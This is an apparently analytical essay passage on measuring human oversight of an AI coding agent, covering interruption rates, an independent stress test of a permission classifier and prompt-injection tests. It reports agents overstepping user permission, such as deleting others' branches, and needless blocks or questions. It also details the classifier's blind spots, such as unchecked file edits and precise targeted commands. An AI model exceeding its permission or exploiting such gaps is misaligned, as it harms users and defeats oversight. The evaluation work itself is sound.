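Claude Code users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts these interruptions per turn, meaning the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. As users gain experience, full automatic approval also rises, from roughly 20% of sessions to more than 40%.

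Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate alone would then be a misleading measure of how much people intervene. Suppose two people each supervise 100 turns, and each turn contains 10 actions that would normally need approval. The new user refuses 30 of the 1,000 approval prompts and interrupts 5 turns, for 35 overrides in total. The experienced user approves every action automatically and interrupts 9 turns, for 9 overrides. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but overrides the agent only about a quarter as often.

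The interruption rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. If experienced users let the agent run twice as long per turn and interrupted just as often per minute, a rate of 5% per turn would rise to almost 10%. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions are unrelated to mistakes by the agent. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, a category that mixes the agent's errors with information the user forgot to give. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

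An agent can also reduce interruptions by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code does this over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and it asks more often than people interrupt. A needless question takes up the user's time as much as an interruption does, but an analyst who counts only interruptions would miss that time.

The intervention rate is more informative alongside a measure of results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell merely because people stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining interventions were necessary.

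### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's general aim was clear but its exact scope often wasn't, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling old computing jobs. Each simulated environment contained things the agent was allowed to change and similar things it wasn't. The agent made or attempted 253 changes.

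| Actions | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| Branch clean-up only | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The unchecked actions were edits to files inside the project. Auto mode lets these through because programmers can normally review and reverse them later. But in the test, some project files controlled jobs or stored data, so an edit could have the same effect as a dangerous command. Excluding these edits lowers the missed-harm rate but raises the false-block rate, even though the number of false blocks stays at 22.

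Anthropic says auto mode would block a broad deletion of remote branches after a vague request, but in the test in the last row, most unsafe branch deletions went through. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier was more likely to block commands with many targets than a precise command aimed at someone else's branch.

The number of false blocks was a poor measure of lost work. Thirteen of the 22 false blocks occurred when the agent tried to restart services, partly because it retried blocked commands one by one. But auto mode also helped most on these tasks. The agent completed 19 of 32 restart tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 14 when nothing checked its actions. Across all 128 tasks, safe completions rose from 38 to 42, a gain that could be due to chance.

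Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases near the limits of the user's permission. If 10% of dangerous actions in real use resembled theirs and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, auto mode would miss about 23% overall. If half resembled theirs, it would miss 49%. The test also used only one model, invented environments and the April 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

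### How much weight the developers' results can bear

Estimates of the harm that auto mode misses vary widely with the choice of dangerous actions.

| Dangerous actions tested | Source | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic, March | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements | Anthropic and Apollo Research, August | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, August | 11% |
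| Real cases of overstepping | Anthropic, March | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues, April | 81% |

Anthropic produced or commissioned the first four results, and a developer chooses which tests to run and which to publish. The results may still be accurate, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic, so its result is more convincing than one from a test Anthropic could have prepared for. Before the improvements, the missed-harm rate across the shared and secret attacks was 12%.

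Another commissioned test shows that a low rate of harm isn't always due to the overseer. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But when Trajectory Labs bypassed the permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost no harm for auto mode to prevent. The same test gives a clearer estimate of the benefit of Auto-review, which cut the success rate of attacks on an OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version soon afterwards. Willison (2026), a programmer who has warned about such attacks, welcomed the results for Claude but asked for more independent confirmation.

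The evidence on productivity is weaker. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. But these users chose auto mode, and people who were already more productive may have been more likely to choose it. Suppose half of all programmers complete 12 pull requests a month and the other half complete 8. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second adopt auto mode, adopters average 11.2 and the others 8.8, a 27% difference even if auto mode has no effect. Pull requests also vary in size and quality, so 25% more of them may not mean 25% more useful work.

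Randomly assigning programmers to auto mode or manual approval would remove this problem. A change of default could also help, because it switches many people who didn't ask for it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default on some plans first and is now the default on all of them. Anthropic could compare changes in output and harmful actions between the plans that switched early and those that switched later. The comparison would have to include everyone whose default changed, even those who went back to manual approval, to avoid the same selection problem.
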